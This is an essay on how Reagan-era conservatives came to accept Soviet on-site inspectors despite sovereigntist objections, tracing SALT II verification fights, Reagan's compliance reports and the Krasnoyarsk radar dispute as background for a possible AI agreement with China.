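# Why American Conservatives Accepted Foreign Arms Inspectors, and Whether an AI Agreement Could Repeat It

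## What is sovereigntism, and why do foreign arms inspectors test it?

Sovereigntism is the view that international law and institutions threaten American self-government and that Americans should therefore resist them. Most people who hold it are conservatives. Yet between 1987 and 1992 two Republican presidents, Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, signed three treaties that opened American missile plants, military bases and airspace to a rival power. The Senate approved all three: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of land-based missiles; START I, which cut long-range nuclear weapons; and the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory.

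In June 1988 thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah. They watched the gates of the Hercules plant in Magna, which had built the Pershing II missile, and examined every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile (Lifflander, 2012, *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*). American inspectors kept a similar watch on a factory at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, which had been closed to foreigners. The INF Treaty allowed both sides to continue these inspections for thirteen years.

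If people who distrust outside authority accepted foreign arms inspectors, they might accept similar inspections in an agreement with China on artificial intelligence. But this inference holds only if the arms inspections violated sovereigntist principles, so it matters what those principles are.

### A new name for an old suspicion

The name "sovereigntist" came into use after the treaties. Peter Spiro (2000), in *The New Sovereigntists*, applied it to a group of law professors and think-tank analysts whose influence in Washington alarmed him. Spiro, himself a law professor, did not think "isolationist" was the right word for them, because they did not object to engagement abroad. They held that the United States could choose the international agreements that suited it and refuse the rest, which he called "international law a la carte".

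Spiro sorted their arguments into three groups. The first was about the content of treaties, which they said were vague and reached into domestic affairs. Jack Goldsmith, then at the University of Chicago, asked whether a human rights covenant's ban on discrimination by "status" would cover weight or beauty. The second was about process. They objected that officials whom no American had elected were making the rules, and that brazen violators signed treaties without any intention of complying, which put the law-abiding United States at a disadvantage. Third, they argued that the United States could stay out of treaties because it was strong enough to and because its Constitution sometimes required it to. Spiro rejected all three arguments. He replied that the Constitution's guarantee of due process was also vague when the states ratified it, and that member governments keep international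 organisations under tight control.

For arms control, the process argument contains two conflicting complaints. People who fear that the other side will cheat want more inspection, while those who fear unaccountable foreigners want less, at least at home. A conservative could easily have both fears about the INF Treaty, and conservatives' acceptance of inspectors depended largely on which was stronger.

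Spiro traced the complaint about cheating back to Cold War critics of international law, but he thought anti-internationalism was then too closely tied to conspiracy theories to win serious support among policy elites. The Senate voted on the INF Treaty in 1988, twelve years before his essay, so the word "sovereigntist" fits those senators only in hindsight.

The worry goes back much further. In March 1919 Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican leader of the Senate, debated the League of Nations with A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, before 3,000 people in Boston. The political scientist Stewart Patrick opens *The Sovereignty Wars* (Brookings, 2017) with this debate. Lodge said he did not oppose every kind of league, but he objected that this one would pledge Americans to defend every member's borders, give foreigners a say over immigration and tariffs, and include no provision for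 leaving. Lowell answered that practically every treaty limits what Congress might otherwise do, and that the Senate consents to each one freely. The Senate rejected the League the following year.

Lowell's answer is a problem for the strictest sort of sovereigntism. Donald Trump promised in 2016 never to enter "any agreement that reduces our ability to control our own affairs". Taken literally, that promise rules out every arms treaty, since the purpose of such treaties is to give up the freedom to build some weapon. Anyone who wants to keep some treaties needs a different rule for deciding which agreements to reject.

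### The sovereigntists' own case

John Fonte of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in an interview about his book *Sovereignty or Submission* that the consent of the governed is the only moral basis of legitimate government (Lopez, *Ready to Submit?*, 2011). Scholars usually speak of "Westphalian" sovereignty, which belongs to states. Fonte prefers "Philadelphian" sovereignty, after the city where the framers wrote the Constitution, because Americans think of sovereignty as belonging to "We the People". On this view, a government that hands decisions to a foreign body gives away authority it only holds in trust for the people.

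W. James Antle III, who reviewed the book favorably for The Washington Times (2011), applied the principle by asking how anyone appeals a decision of the International Criminal Court and who elects the World Trade Organization. These are fair questions, and people can ask them without believing in a plot for world government.

Fonte accepts treaties in principle. According to Patrick's *U.S. Sovereignty at Bay?*, he distinguishes "international" cooperation, in which sovereign states negotiate rules with one another, from two kinds that he opposes. In "transnational" cooperation, networks of judges and lawyers settle norms outside any national political process. In "supranational" cooperation, authority passes from the nation to some higher body. Patrick thinks the danger is greatly overstated. He points out that in Fonte's own examples the United States repeatedly refused to go along. The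 Bush administration's delegates walked out of the United Nations racism conference at Durban in 2001, and the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty. This is a good reply to the claim of an existential threat but a weaker one to sovereigntism, since a sovereigntist could say that the refusals happened because people like Fonte insisted on them.

The treaties that Fonte attacks by name mostly fit his distinction. In *One Nation*, his review of Patrick's book in the Claremont Review of Books, he objects to the Law of the Sea convention because a 21-member tribunal would have the final word in disputes, and to the disability convention partly because American homeschooling groups feared for parental rights. His principle seems to permit bargains between two governments, such as the one that put Soviet inspectors at a factory gate in Utah, even though those inspectors look much more intrusive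 than either convention.

### Consent, and who holds the power afterwards

Under the Constitution, a president can negotiate and sign a treaty but needs the Senate's "advice and consent" to ratify it. That takes two thirds of the senators present, so thirty-four can block a treaty when all hundred are there.

Sovereigntists tend to like the requirement that two thirds of the Senate approve a treaty. In January 2009 John Bolton, a former ambassador to the United Nations, and John Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in the *New York Times* that presidents must submit important foreign commitments to that vote rather than rely on simple majorities in both houses of Congress. Their article called the Treaty Clause a "bulwark" against unwise foreign commitments, and *The Lawless World of John Yoo* (Harper's, 2009) quoted the passage as evidence of a plan for obstruction. *Uh oh, I appear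 to agree with John Bolton and John Yoo* (Dorf on Law, 2009) pointed out that the liberal scholar Laurence Tribe had argued much the same in 1995. A treaty that wins two thirds of the Senate has therefore passed the test of consent that sovereigntists prefer.

What the Senate consents to still varies a great deal. A bilateral treaty binds two states, and each deals directly with the other. Some multilateral treaties also create an organisation with staff and powers of its own. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, give the lawyers' version of the difference. A state that promises to behave in a certain way has made a commitment. Delegation begins when two or more states grant an international body the authority to make decisions or take actions. (Curtis Bradley was one of the scholars whom Spiro had labelled New Sovereigntists.)

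The INF Treaty consisted almost entirely of commitments. Its Special Verification Commission was a meeting of the two governments, which either could call to settle questions about compliance and agree on improvements. Neither side could outvote the other. Each could also withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, whereas Lodge had asked for an exit in 1919 and found none. The text in the Reagan Library (1987) describes withdrawal as something a party does "in exercising its national sovereignty".

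The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States ratified in 1997, is the usual contrast. It created an organisation whose permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, picks and inspects sites. In *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution*, Yoo objected that no American official could remove these inspectors or give them orders. He wrote that traditional agreements put duties on governments, which then enforce them on their own citizens, whereas this one sent an outside body directly into private plants.

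No American official could give orders to a Soviet inspector either, so unaccountability alone cannot separate the two cases. Control over the terms is a better distinction. The American government had negotiated the list of places that Soviet inspectors could enter, it could reject individual inspectors for the Magna post, and it was negotiating with only one other government, which faced the same exposure at home.

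### How one state checks another

Arms control specialists distinguish monitoring, which is gathering information, from verification, which is judging from that information whether a party is keeping the agreement. The judgement is partly political. Two officials can look at the same photograph and disagree about whether it shows a violation, or whether the violation matters.

The least intrusive source of information is "national technical means," the treaty term for a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts. These operate from outside the other state's territory, so no foreigner has to enter the country. Even so, the INF Treaty forbade each party to interfere with the other's technical means or to use concealment that would defeat them.

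Satellites cannot see inside a closed container. Lifflander explains that Votkinsk made both the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25, which was slightly larger and also travelled on a truck, so the Americans needed to know that no SS-20 was leaving inside an SS-25. They could only check this through on-site inspection, in which one party's inspectors visit a place where the other keeps, makes or destroys limited weapons, or used to. Declared sites are those that a party lists in the treaty's data and therefore opens to inspection. A challenge inspection is a visit, at short notice, to a place where the other side only suspects a violation. These inspections seem to intrude most on sovereignty, because the foreign party chooses the place.

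### Authority, autonomy and influence

People mean different things by sovereignty, and Patrick's book separates three meanings. Authority is a state's exclusive and legitimate right to make rules. Autonomy is its ability to make and carry out decisions independently. Influence is its ability to advance its interests. States often trade one for another, which Patrick calls a "sovereignty bargain". He thinks Americans usually give up autonomy to gain influence and very rarely give up authority.

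The INF Treaty's inspection protocol, in the copy kept online by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, shows how a single clause can touch one of these and leave the others more or less alone:

- **Authority.** Inspectors had the immunity from local courts that diplomats enjoy. If a Soviet inspector had committed a crime in Utah, no American court could have tried the case unless Moscow waived that immunity. The government could have had the inspector removed from the country. None of this changed which missiles the United States could build or where it could move them.
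- **Autonomy.** During a short inspection of a base, no vehicle big enough to carry a treaty-limited missile could leave until the inspectors had checked it. An American commander therefore lost some freedom of movement for a day or so. American law remained supreme, and the restriction was one that Washington had agreed to.
- **Influence.** The treaty let Americans station inspectors at Votkinsk. That right gave Washington a way of catching a violation, and in itself it cost no authority or autonomy, since the duty to open the gates fell on Moscow. The price was in the matching right at Magna.

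Of these, only the immunity clause comes close to what Fonte cares about most, and it is a mild case. Every foreign embassy in Washington has the same privilege, and the inspectors still had a duty to respect American law.

Fonte distrusts splitting sovereignty into parts. He argues that doing so makes the supremacy of the Constitution one more thing to bargain with, and he quotes Patrick's remark that a liberal internationalist might accept a loss of autonomy or "conceivably, even authority" to solve a global problem. He has a point about where the argument could lead, but the split is still useful for inspections because objectors then have to specify which part of sovereignty is at stake. A senator who dislikes having a truck held at a gate is making a very different complaint from one who thinks a treaty has displaced the Constitution, even if both call it sovereignty.

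### What would count as a counterexample

Three things would have to be true for these treaties to show that sovereigntists can accept a real cost to sovereignty.

Accepting foreign inspectors tests sovereigntism only if conservatives could see that they were giving up something sovereigntists value. Foreign officials living beside an American missile plant were easy to see, but it is harder to say whether their presence meant giving up anything of that kind. If sovereigntism objects only to bodies with powers of their own, then conservatives who voted for the INF Treaty, a reciprocal bargain between two governments, were applying their principles. That would mean the form of an agreement matters more than how deeply inspectors can look, but it would be weak evidence of whether conservatives would accept an international agency.

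Inspections test sovereigntism only if conservatives also recognised that foreign inspectors would limit American sovereignty. The evidence is what conservatives said at the time, but not every objection was about sovereignty. A senator who warned that Moscow would cheat was worried about the Soviet Union, but one who warned about Soviet officers in American factories may have been worried about sovereignty, or only about spying, a practical danger that better site rules might reduce.

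They must also have accepted the inspections while still opposing outside authority in general. A yes vote from a moderate Republican who never minded international institutions doesn't show this, and a loyal Republican may have voted yes to support Reagan. The useful cases are people with a record of resisting outside authority who saw that the inspections would limit American self-government and judged them worthwhile anyway. A senator who thought only about getting American inspectors into Votkinsk, and not about Soviet inspectors in Magna, would not count.

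## How did verification become a conservative demand in the fight over SALT II?

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, the second treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in Vienna on 18 June 1979, but the full Senate never voted on it. The treaty gave neither country the right to send inspectors to the other. Critics complained, among many other things, that Washington could not tell whether Moscow was complying. Under Ronald Reagan, that complaint became a demand for inspectors on Soviet soil.

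### What the treaty limited and how Washington would check it

SALT II limited each side to a total of 2,400 long-range nuclear missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Within that total, each side could have up to 1,200 launchers for missiles with MIRVs, which are warheads that one missile can send to separate targets. No more than 820 of those launchers could be on land.

Satellites could count silos and submarines, but not the warheads on each missile. The negotiators dealt with this through counting rules, which appear in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty. Once either side had tested a type of launcher with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted against the MIRV ceiling, whatever it actually held. The treaty also allowed each side one new type of light land-based missile. A missile was "new" if, for example, its length, diameter,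 launch weight or payload differed from an existing missile's by more than 5 percent.

A photograph of a silo cannot show a 5 percent difference in payload, so the Americans needed telemetry, the engineering data that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. The treaty let each side encrypt its telemetry except where encryption impeded verification. If the two governments disagreed about whether particular encryption impeded verification, they could discuss it in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that heard complaints.

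The administration's standard was "adequate" verification. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency explained the term in a February 1978 report, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed in *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978). The agency admitted that some cheating might go undetected. It considered verification adequate if the United States would discover, in time to respond, any cheating big enough to alter the strategic balance. It expected American weapons programmes to make up for whatever the satellites missed. The agency also thought that Soviet planners would be cautious and would see a high risk in a detection chance of slightly under 50 percent, which American analysts would call low confidence.

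At a closed hearing in November 1977, John Glenn, a Democratic senator from Ohio, asked Secretary of State Cyrus Vance to imagine a Soviet missile built for 50 or 75 warheads that released only four or five in tests. Vance replied that relying on an untested system in war would be a terrible risk. The finished treaty partly addressed Glenn's concern by limiting how many times a missile could manoeuvre to release a warhead during a test, even if no warhead came off. But the Americans could enforce that limit only if they could watch the tests.

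### The listening posts in Iran

Early in 1979, after the Iranian revolution, the United States lost two listening posts near the Soviet border. The posts had tracked Soviet test missiles soon after launch, while they were still at low altitude. Similar stations in Turkey were older and farther away and missed some of this data.

Stansfield Turner, the director of Central Intelligence, reportedly told senators in private that the country could not fully recover from the loss until 1984. Defense Secretary Harold Brown then agreed, in a public statement that appeared in The New York Times' *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (1979), that full recovery would take until 1983 or 1984, but he estimated that the United States could regain enough capacity "to verify adequately" in about a year. Each new Soviet missile needed some 20 test flights spread over several years, so American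 analysts could miss a few and still judge the programme as a whole.

This argument was reasonable by the administration's own definition, but it was politically hard to make because the equipment was gone and the official verdict had not changed. Jake Garn, a Utah Republican, called verification "an impossible task". Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, said that nobody could "legitimately say that treaty can be verified", according to *The Key SALT Issue*, a 1979 news report.

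When reporters asked about the gap between the CIA and the White House, an agency spokesman said that verification was "a policy function ultimately performed by the President," according to *U.S. Says Arms Talks Have Now Resolved Virtually All Issues*. Specialists do separate monitoring from verification in this way, but Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the first SALT agreements, thought it looked like a trick. In a memorandum to himself that June, he wrote that the executive branch had "done an Alice in Wonderland on us" by describing the CIA's work as monitoring, so that nobody could ask the agency about verification any more.

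### Unequal or unverifiable?

Nitze was the best-known voice of the Committee on the Present Danger, a group of national security veterans that campaigned for higher defence spending and a harder line on Moscow. The committee had members from both parties. Nitze was a registered Democrat, and other members included Eugene Rostow, a former undersecretary of state, and Reagan. After meeting Nitze, Rostow and others from the committee in August 1977, Carter wrote in his diary that they had "insinuated that we were on the verge of catastrophe".

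*The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, sets out Nitze's case. The treaty let the Soviet Union keep about 300 very large missiles of a kind the United States did not have. Each side could have 820 MIRVed missiles on land, but Nitze expected the Americans to reach only 550 before the treaty expired in 1985. He calculated that by then a Soviet first strike could destroy 90 percent of America's land-based missiles while using only a third of the Soviet Union's MIRVed ones. An American president would still have submarines and bombers, but if he used them on Soviet cities, the Soviets would destroy American cities, so he would probably give in. Nitze thought that knowing how such a war would end would make the Soviets bolder in places like the Middle East, though he did not think they wanted the war itself.

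Many people found this far-fetched. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, called the scenarios "highly implausible", though he agreed that the American missiles were becoming vulnerable.

Nitze's scenario does not depend on Soviet cheating. Moscow could have complied fully with SALT II and still had its 300 heavy missiles, and inspectors would only have confirmed that they were there. Better monitoring could therefore address the charge that the treaty was unverifiable, but addressing the charge that it was unequal would have required a different bargain or more American weapons. Critics usually made both charges together, so it is hard to tell how much the one about verification mattered.

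Barry Goldwater, the Arizona Republican, had read the Senate Intelligence Committee's 14-volume study of verification and concluded that the treaty was verifiable, but he still intended to vote against it, as Marsh (1979) reported at the end of July in *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*. Joe Biden, then a Democratic senator, had expected verification to be "the cutting issue", but he also now found the treaty verifiable. That month, critics on the Armed Services Committee pressed Brown on imbalances and omissions and suggested that the treaty was unfair to the United States (Kaiser (1979), in *Brown Defends SALT II Before Its Critics on Senate Panel*). Glenn was still undecided and was considering conditions that included advance notice of every missile test and a voluntary end to encryption, but not inspectors in Soviet plants.

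Sovereignty hardly came up. In *What the Cross Examination of Kissinger Revealed*, the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, who might have been expected to raise it, criticized the treaty's "loopholes, inequalities, and ambiguities" and inadequate satellite surveillance. She also complained that Brezhnev had ordered the United States not to meddle in Iran and that Carter had meekly agreed, but that complaint was about a threat to American independence from Soviet power rather than from international law. SALT II gave opponents little basis for a sovereignty objection anyway, since it sent no foreigners to American bases and had much the same withdrawal clause as the later INF Treaty.

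The closest thing to a sovereigntist objection came three years later, in June 1982, when four senators who supported Reagan warned him about the constitutional consequences of a joint resolution on keeping to the SALT limits. Opponents called the resolution "de facto ratification" (St. John (1982), in *Senators challenge president on SALT*). A joint resolution needs only a simple majority in each house, so the senators were probably defending the Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties. They were worried about who in Washington had to consent, not about foreign authority over Americans.

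### The price of a hawk's support

The Senate had been much easier to persuade in 1972. The SALT I agreements also relied on satellites, and they left the Soviet Union ahead in missile numbers, yet each passed by 88 votes to 2. *The Ratification Premium*, a 2018 study by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz that draws on papers in the Carter Library, found that doubts about trust and verification were not widespread in the SALT I debate. Dependence on satellites therefore cannot by itself explain the revolt of 1979. By then the Soviet arsenal had grown, détente was failing, and President Carter had promised to cut defence spending and had cancelled the B-1 bomber.

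Kreps and colleagues argue that a dovish president can still win over the Senate, but he has to make concessions that a hawk would not need to make, a "ratification premium". Carter needed a hawkish senator to tell the others that the treaty was safe. After the 1978 elections, Madeleine Albright, then on the National Security Council staff, estimated that the White House had to persuade 20 of 24 undecided senators.

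The Carter administration had put a protégé of Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, on the negotiating team, but the protégé resigned just before the signing and Jackson compared the treaty to appeasement at Munich. Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, had helped Carter pass the Panama Canal treaties. But he was also thinking of running for president, and White House aides predicted that he would demand a "huge and well-publicized price" for his support. He came out against SALT II on 27 June.

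That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom colleagues trusted on military questions. Nunn had some concerns about verification, but he mainly wanted more money for defence. He asked for spending to rise by at least 4 to 5 percent after inflation, when Carter had proposed 3. Carter resisted in July, gave some ground in October and announced about 4 percent on 12 December. "I smell ratification," one conservative opponent told *The Washington Post*.

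Foreign crises then upset the bargain. In August news broke of a Soviet brigade in Cuba, which delayed the hearings and made American intelligence look careless. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by only 9 votes to 6 in November, just after Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate.

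It is debatable how close Carter had come to winning ratification. Kreps and colleagues cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who believes the Senate would have approved the treaty in middle to late August. *The case for proceeding directly to SALT III*, an opponent's article in the Christian Science Monitor in November 1980, claimed that the treaty lacked the votes even before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Nunn was not fully satisfied either. Five days after Carter's December offer, he and eighteen other senators wrote to complain that America's military position was slipping. The archives show that a deal was within reach, but not that Carter had 67 votes. They also show that Nunn wanted a bigger defence budget in return for his support, and that inspectors were not part of the deal.

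### From "adequate" to "effective"

The Reagan administration changed its standard for verification from "adequate" to "effective." In *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey (1987) wrote that in practice this meant emphasizing on-site inspection. The administration had concluded that the verification terms of SALT II and other treaties did not meet the new standard. Reagan still kept to the unratified treaty's limits until 1986, while accusing Moscow of breaking them.

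Dewey attacked the reasoning behind the old standard. Carter's officials had assumed that the risk of detection would deter cheating, that a cheater would gain little of military value, and that the Standing Consultative Commission would answer complaints satisfactorily. Dewey thought experience had refuted all of this, and that detecting a violation did not mean Washington would agree on how to respond.

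A more cynical reading of the new standard is that someone who disliked arms control could ask for inspectors, sound reasonable, and count on never getting a treaty. Moscow had consistently refused to let foreign inspectors in until the mid-1980s. Goldwater's position gives this reading some support, since verification plainly did not decide his vote. So does the timing of an American retreat in 1987. In July, as Moscow was becoming more open to inspection in principle, Mikhail Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban on intermediate-range missiles. On 24 August, Washington cut its demand for short-notice inspections from all facilities to a handful and dropped its demand for permanent monitoring of missile plants. (The final treaty restored that monitoring at one plant on each side.) Dewey, meanwhile, was warning that even inspectors might not be enough, because the Soviets could build missiles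 in a secret factory.

The hawks reasonably replied that the weapons had changed. Silos stayed in place, but the SS-20 travelled on a truck and fitted inside a shed. In Dewey's hypothetical example, the Americans count 440 SS-20 launchers when the Soviets really have 800. If the two sides agree to cut the force by half, Washington believes that 220 are left when there are 400. Moscow could also learn a great deal about American weapons from newspapers and congressional hearings, while Washington had nothing comparable to read. Dewey traced the demand for inspectors back to Harry Truman in 1950.

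The retreat of August 1987 also has an innocent explanation. A total ban is easier to check than a limit, because any missile seen is a violation.

Some hawks probably expected Moscow to refuse inspections, and a few may have hoped it would, but those who expected a refusal could still have needed the inspections. Whatever the hawks' motives, Moscow's refusal also let conservatives demand inspectors without deciding whether they would accept Soviet ones in America, since any right to inspect Soviet plants was likely to be mutual.

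## What did the compliance reports and the Krasnoyarsk radar dispute change?

During the SALT II debate, critics warned that Moscow could cheat without Washington noticing. By 1984 the Reagan administration was saying that it had detected Soviet cheating. In its arms control legislation for the 1984 fiscal year, Congress ordered the president to report on "the compliance or noncompliance of the Soviet Union" with its agreements.

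Reagan had already set up a group of senior officials to study Soviet compliance, but some conservatives thought he was too slow. In August 1983 the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* complained that his administration had been "strangely silent" about a huge radar that an American satellite had photographed near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The radar became the most famous item on the official list of Soviet violations.

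### Seven charges

Reagan sent Congress the first compliance report on 23 January 1984. His message and fact sheet covered seven matters, and his officials were more certain about some than others (Reagan Library, 1984). They updated their findings in February 1985 (Reagan, *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*).

| Charge | Agreement | January 1984 | February 1985 |
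|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping biological weapons and helping to use toxins in Asia | Biological Weapons Convention, Geneva Protocol | Violation | Violation |
| Giving poor notice of a 1981 military exercise | Helsinki Final Act | Violation | Violation |
| Encrypting missile test data | SALT II | Violation | Violation |
| Testing a second new missile, the SS-25 | SALT II | Probable violation | Violation |
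| Deploying the SS-16 missile | SALT II | Probable violation | Probable violation |
| Testing nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Likely violation | Likely violation |
| Building the Krasnoyarsk radar | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Almost certain violation | Violation |

In the second report, Reagan's officials also added new charges, but they called the evidence about mobile missile defences ambiguous and found that the Soviets were following the SALT I rules on dismantled silos and submarines.

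Boris Yeltsin confirmed part of the biological charge in 1992, when he admitted that the Soviet Union had kept a secret germ-weapons programme. But many scientists came to doubt the claim about toxins in South-East Asia, because the supposed residue closely resembled bee droppings.

The SS-25 charge shows how officials reached a firm finding from thin evidence. The Soviets had declared the SS-24 as the one new light missile that SALT II allowed them. When they also tested the SS-25, they said it was not a new type. American officials replied that it broke the rules either way. If it was an existing type, its single warhead had to make up at least half the weight of the missile's total payload, so that the missile could not quickly be converted to carry several. Washington had data from only one test, in which the warhead was too light.

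In January 1984 the officials described the evidence on the "new type" question as "somewhat ambiguous". A year later they dropped the word "probable", and Reagan's covering message did not explain what had changed. There was also a legal difficulty, because the United States had made clear in 1981 that it would not ratify SALT II. By the administration's own account, Moscow had only a political commitment to the treaty after that.

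### A radar facing the wrong way

The Krasnoyarsk case was much stronger. The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against ballistic missiles and barred each side from building one that covered its whole country. Large radars take years to build, so the treaty also controlled where each side could put them. Article VI(b), in the text kept by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, required each side to place new early-warning radars "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar in that position can warn of an attack, but one deep inside the country and pointed across it could also guide interceptors towards incoming warheads, which specialists call battle management.

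The Krasnoyarsk radar stood about 465 miles from the nearest border, the one with Mongolia, and Dewey reported that it faced across more than 2,200 miles of Soviet territory. He also wrote that American intelligence missed it for about 18 months because nobody knew to look there.

Moscow said that the station tracked satellites, a use that the treaty allowed anywhere. But the building looked the same as a radar at Pechora that the Soviets had admitted was for early warning, as a senator argued in a speech reproduced in the CIA's *Introduction of Bills and Joint Resolutions*. The Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded in a note of 24 December 1986, which George Washington University has published, that the station "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced inward.

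The Soviets seem to have built the radar near Krasnoyarsk to save money. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon retells the account of two former Soviet experts. They said the Soviets wanted to cover the north-eastern approaches, but a legal site such as Norilsk had brutal weather and no infrastructure, so the defence minister and the General Staff preferred a cheaper place inland. If this is right, the Reagan administration was correct that the radar was illegal, but the Pentagon was probably wrong that it was for battle management.

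Moscow, in turn, accused the United States of violating the treaty by replacing its old early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, as Krasnoyarsk's did. Neither site is on the edge of American territory. Washington replied that the treaty restricted only radars deployed "in the future" and that it had operated radars at both sites since before 1972. The Soviets had a fair point about the wording, because the treaty's clause on modernisation mentions "ABM systems or their components", and an early-warning radar is not obviously either. But the rule was meant to prevent radars from directing a defence of American cities, and a radar in Greenland or Yorkshire is badly placed to do that. A Soviet memorandum, also published by George Washington University, linked Krasnoyarsk to talks about the radars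 in Britain, so the complaint was useful for bargaining whatever its merits.

### From denial to demolition

In September 1987 the Soviets let three Democratic members of the House, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, visit the unfinished Krasnoyarsk radar station. No treaty gave them the right to go. The trip grew out of contacts between Soviet scientists and the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group. Downey thought the visit had set a precedent "that cannot be undone", but the State Department's spokesman said such tours were "no substitute for effective verification" (Los Angeles Times, 1987).

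By then hardly anyone in Washington defended the radar. The Senate had voted 93 to 2 in February 1987 that it was a clear violation and that Moscow should dismantle it. Paul Warnke, Carter's former chief arms negotiator and no hawk, told Congress at least twice that the radar broke the treaty.

Gorbachev announced a halt to construction in October 1987 but did not give way completely for another two years. In July 1988 his government offered to take the radar down if the Americans would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. The Reagan administration, which wanted to build missile defences and was arguing for a looser reading of the treaty, refused to make concessions to get a violation corrected. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, American officials declared at a review meeting in August that new nuclear arms agreements would be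 "impossible" until the radar was gone, and they considered calling it a "material breach", which would have given them legal grounds to end the treaty. The Soviets then gave the station to their Academy of Sciences. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the quarrel had become a matter of "face".

In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President Bush that the Soviets would dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar without conditions. That month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Secretary of State James Baker that it was an early-warning radar after all, and that the Soviets had built it inland for convenience and to save money. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", had been an open violation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station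 Violated Pact*. Demolition began in spring 1990. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that American and Soviet officials described it as a way to remove an obstacle to a strategic arms treaty.

### Detection without a penalty

While the radar was still standing, some conservatives argued that Washington's main weakness was its response to violations, since it had already detected them. The arms control official Fred Iklé had raised this problem in 1961, arguing that the risk of discovery would deter a cheater only if the cheater also feared losing more from the victim's reaction than it had gained by cheating.

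Robin Ranger of the Heritage Foundation took up the point in *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* (Ranger 1987), as Reagan was about to sign the treaty. He recalled an Italian cruiser, the *Gorizia*, that put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. The British measured it and found it at least 10 percent over the limit in the Washington Naval Treaty, but did nothing because they hoped for better relations with Mussolini. This was about as good as on-site inspection gets, and it made no difference. Ranger thought the Americans were doing the same over Krasnoyarsk. When a television interviewer asked Secretary of State George Shultz what the United States was doing about the radar, he answered, "We tell them that this is a violation."

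Ranger wanted the Senate to attach a standing plan for responding to violations. Washington would write down what it understood the INF Treaty to forbid and fund weapons it could deploy quickly if Moscow cheated. Before each stage of American missile reductions, the president would have to certify that the Soviets were complying, and two thirds of the Senate would have to agree. If either refused, the reductions would stop during an investigation. A new Senate committee would oversee the plan, and the government would argue about suspected violations in public rather than in confidential talks with the Soviets. On Krasnoyarsk, Ranger would have given Moscow a year to dismantle its illegal radars and then ended the ABM Treaty.

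Parts of this plan had respectable precedents. Senator Henry Jackson had made the Kennedy administration accept a programme of military safeguards in return for support of the 1963 test ban. The certification rule was more extreme, because thirty-four senators could have halted American reductions even if the president and the intelligence agencies believed that Moscow was complying. Opponents who lost the vote on the treaty would have had another chance to stop it at every stage.

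Ranger's plan was also easy to reconcile with sovereigntism, because Americans would judge the evidence and decide on the response. He did not ask for a tribunal or an international agency to punish cheating.

Supporters of arms control could later reply that Krasnoyarsk had turned out well. A satellite found the radar before it was working, and the Soviets never finished it and eventually tore it down. The radar also hurt the Soviets somewhat, because Reagan's officials cited it as a reason to abandon the SALT II limits and press on with missile defence.

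This is a good reply, but it depends on unusual circumstances. The radar was thirty storeys high and could not move, whereas a hidden stock of mobile missiles would have been far harder to find or to prove. Even so, almost seven years passed between the radar's discovery and its demolition. Washington's pressure worked because Gorbachev badly wanted a strategic treaty, which Washington could withhold. It had not withheld the INF Treaty in 1987, when Reagan signed it with the radar still standing, and Ranger's complaint was justified on that point.

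### Did the reports block agreements?

Some of Reagan's officials seem to have feared that the compliance reports would weaken Senate support for the INF Treaty. According to Ranger, the State Department's policy planners recommended in May 1987 that the administration ignore or play down past Soviet violations to win that support. The reports did give opponents evidence to use against the treaty. Senator James McClure, an Idaho Republican, cited Reagan's findings to argue that inspections would be "meaningless" if the United States lacked the will to respond to violations.

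Even so, the charges did not stop the INF Treaty. They probably delayed a strategic treaty, because the Americans made the radar's removal a condition for one. When Moscow gave in on the radar, opponents lost a strong argument against signing.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the clearest case in which a complaint led to a better agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1974, but the United States had still not ratified it in 1984, when Reagan's officials called Soviet violations of its 150-kiloton limit "likely". They admitted that the evidence was ambiguous and said they were seeking better verification. The two countries signed a new verification protocol in 1990, and the treaty came into force that year.

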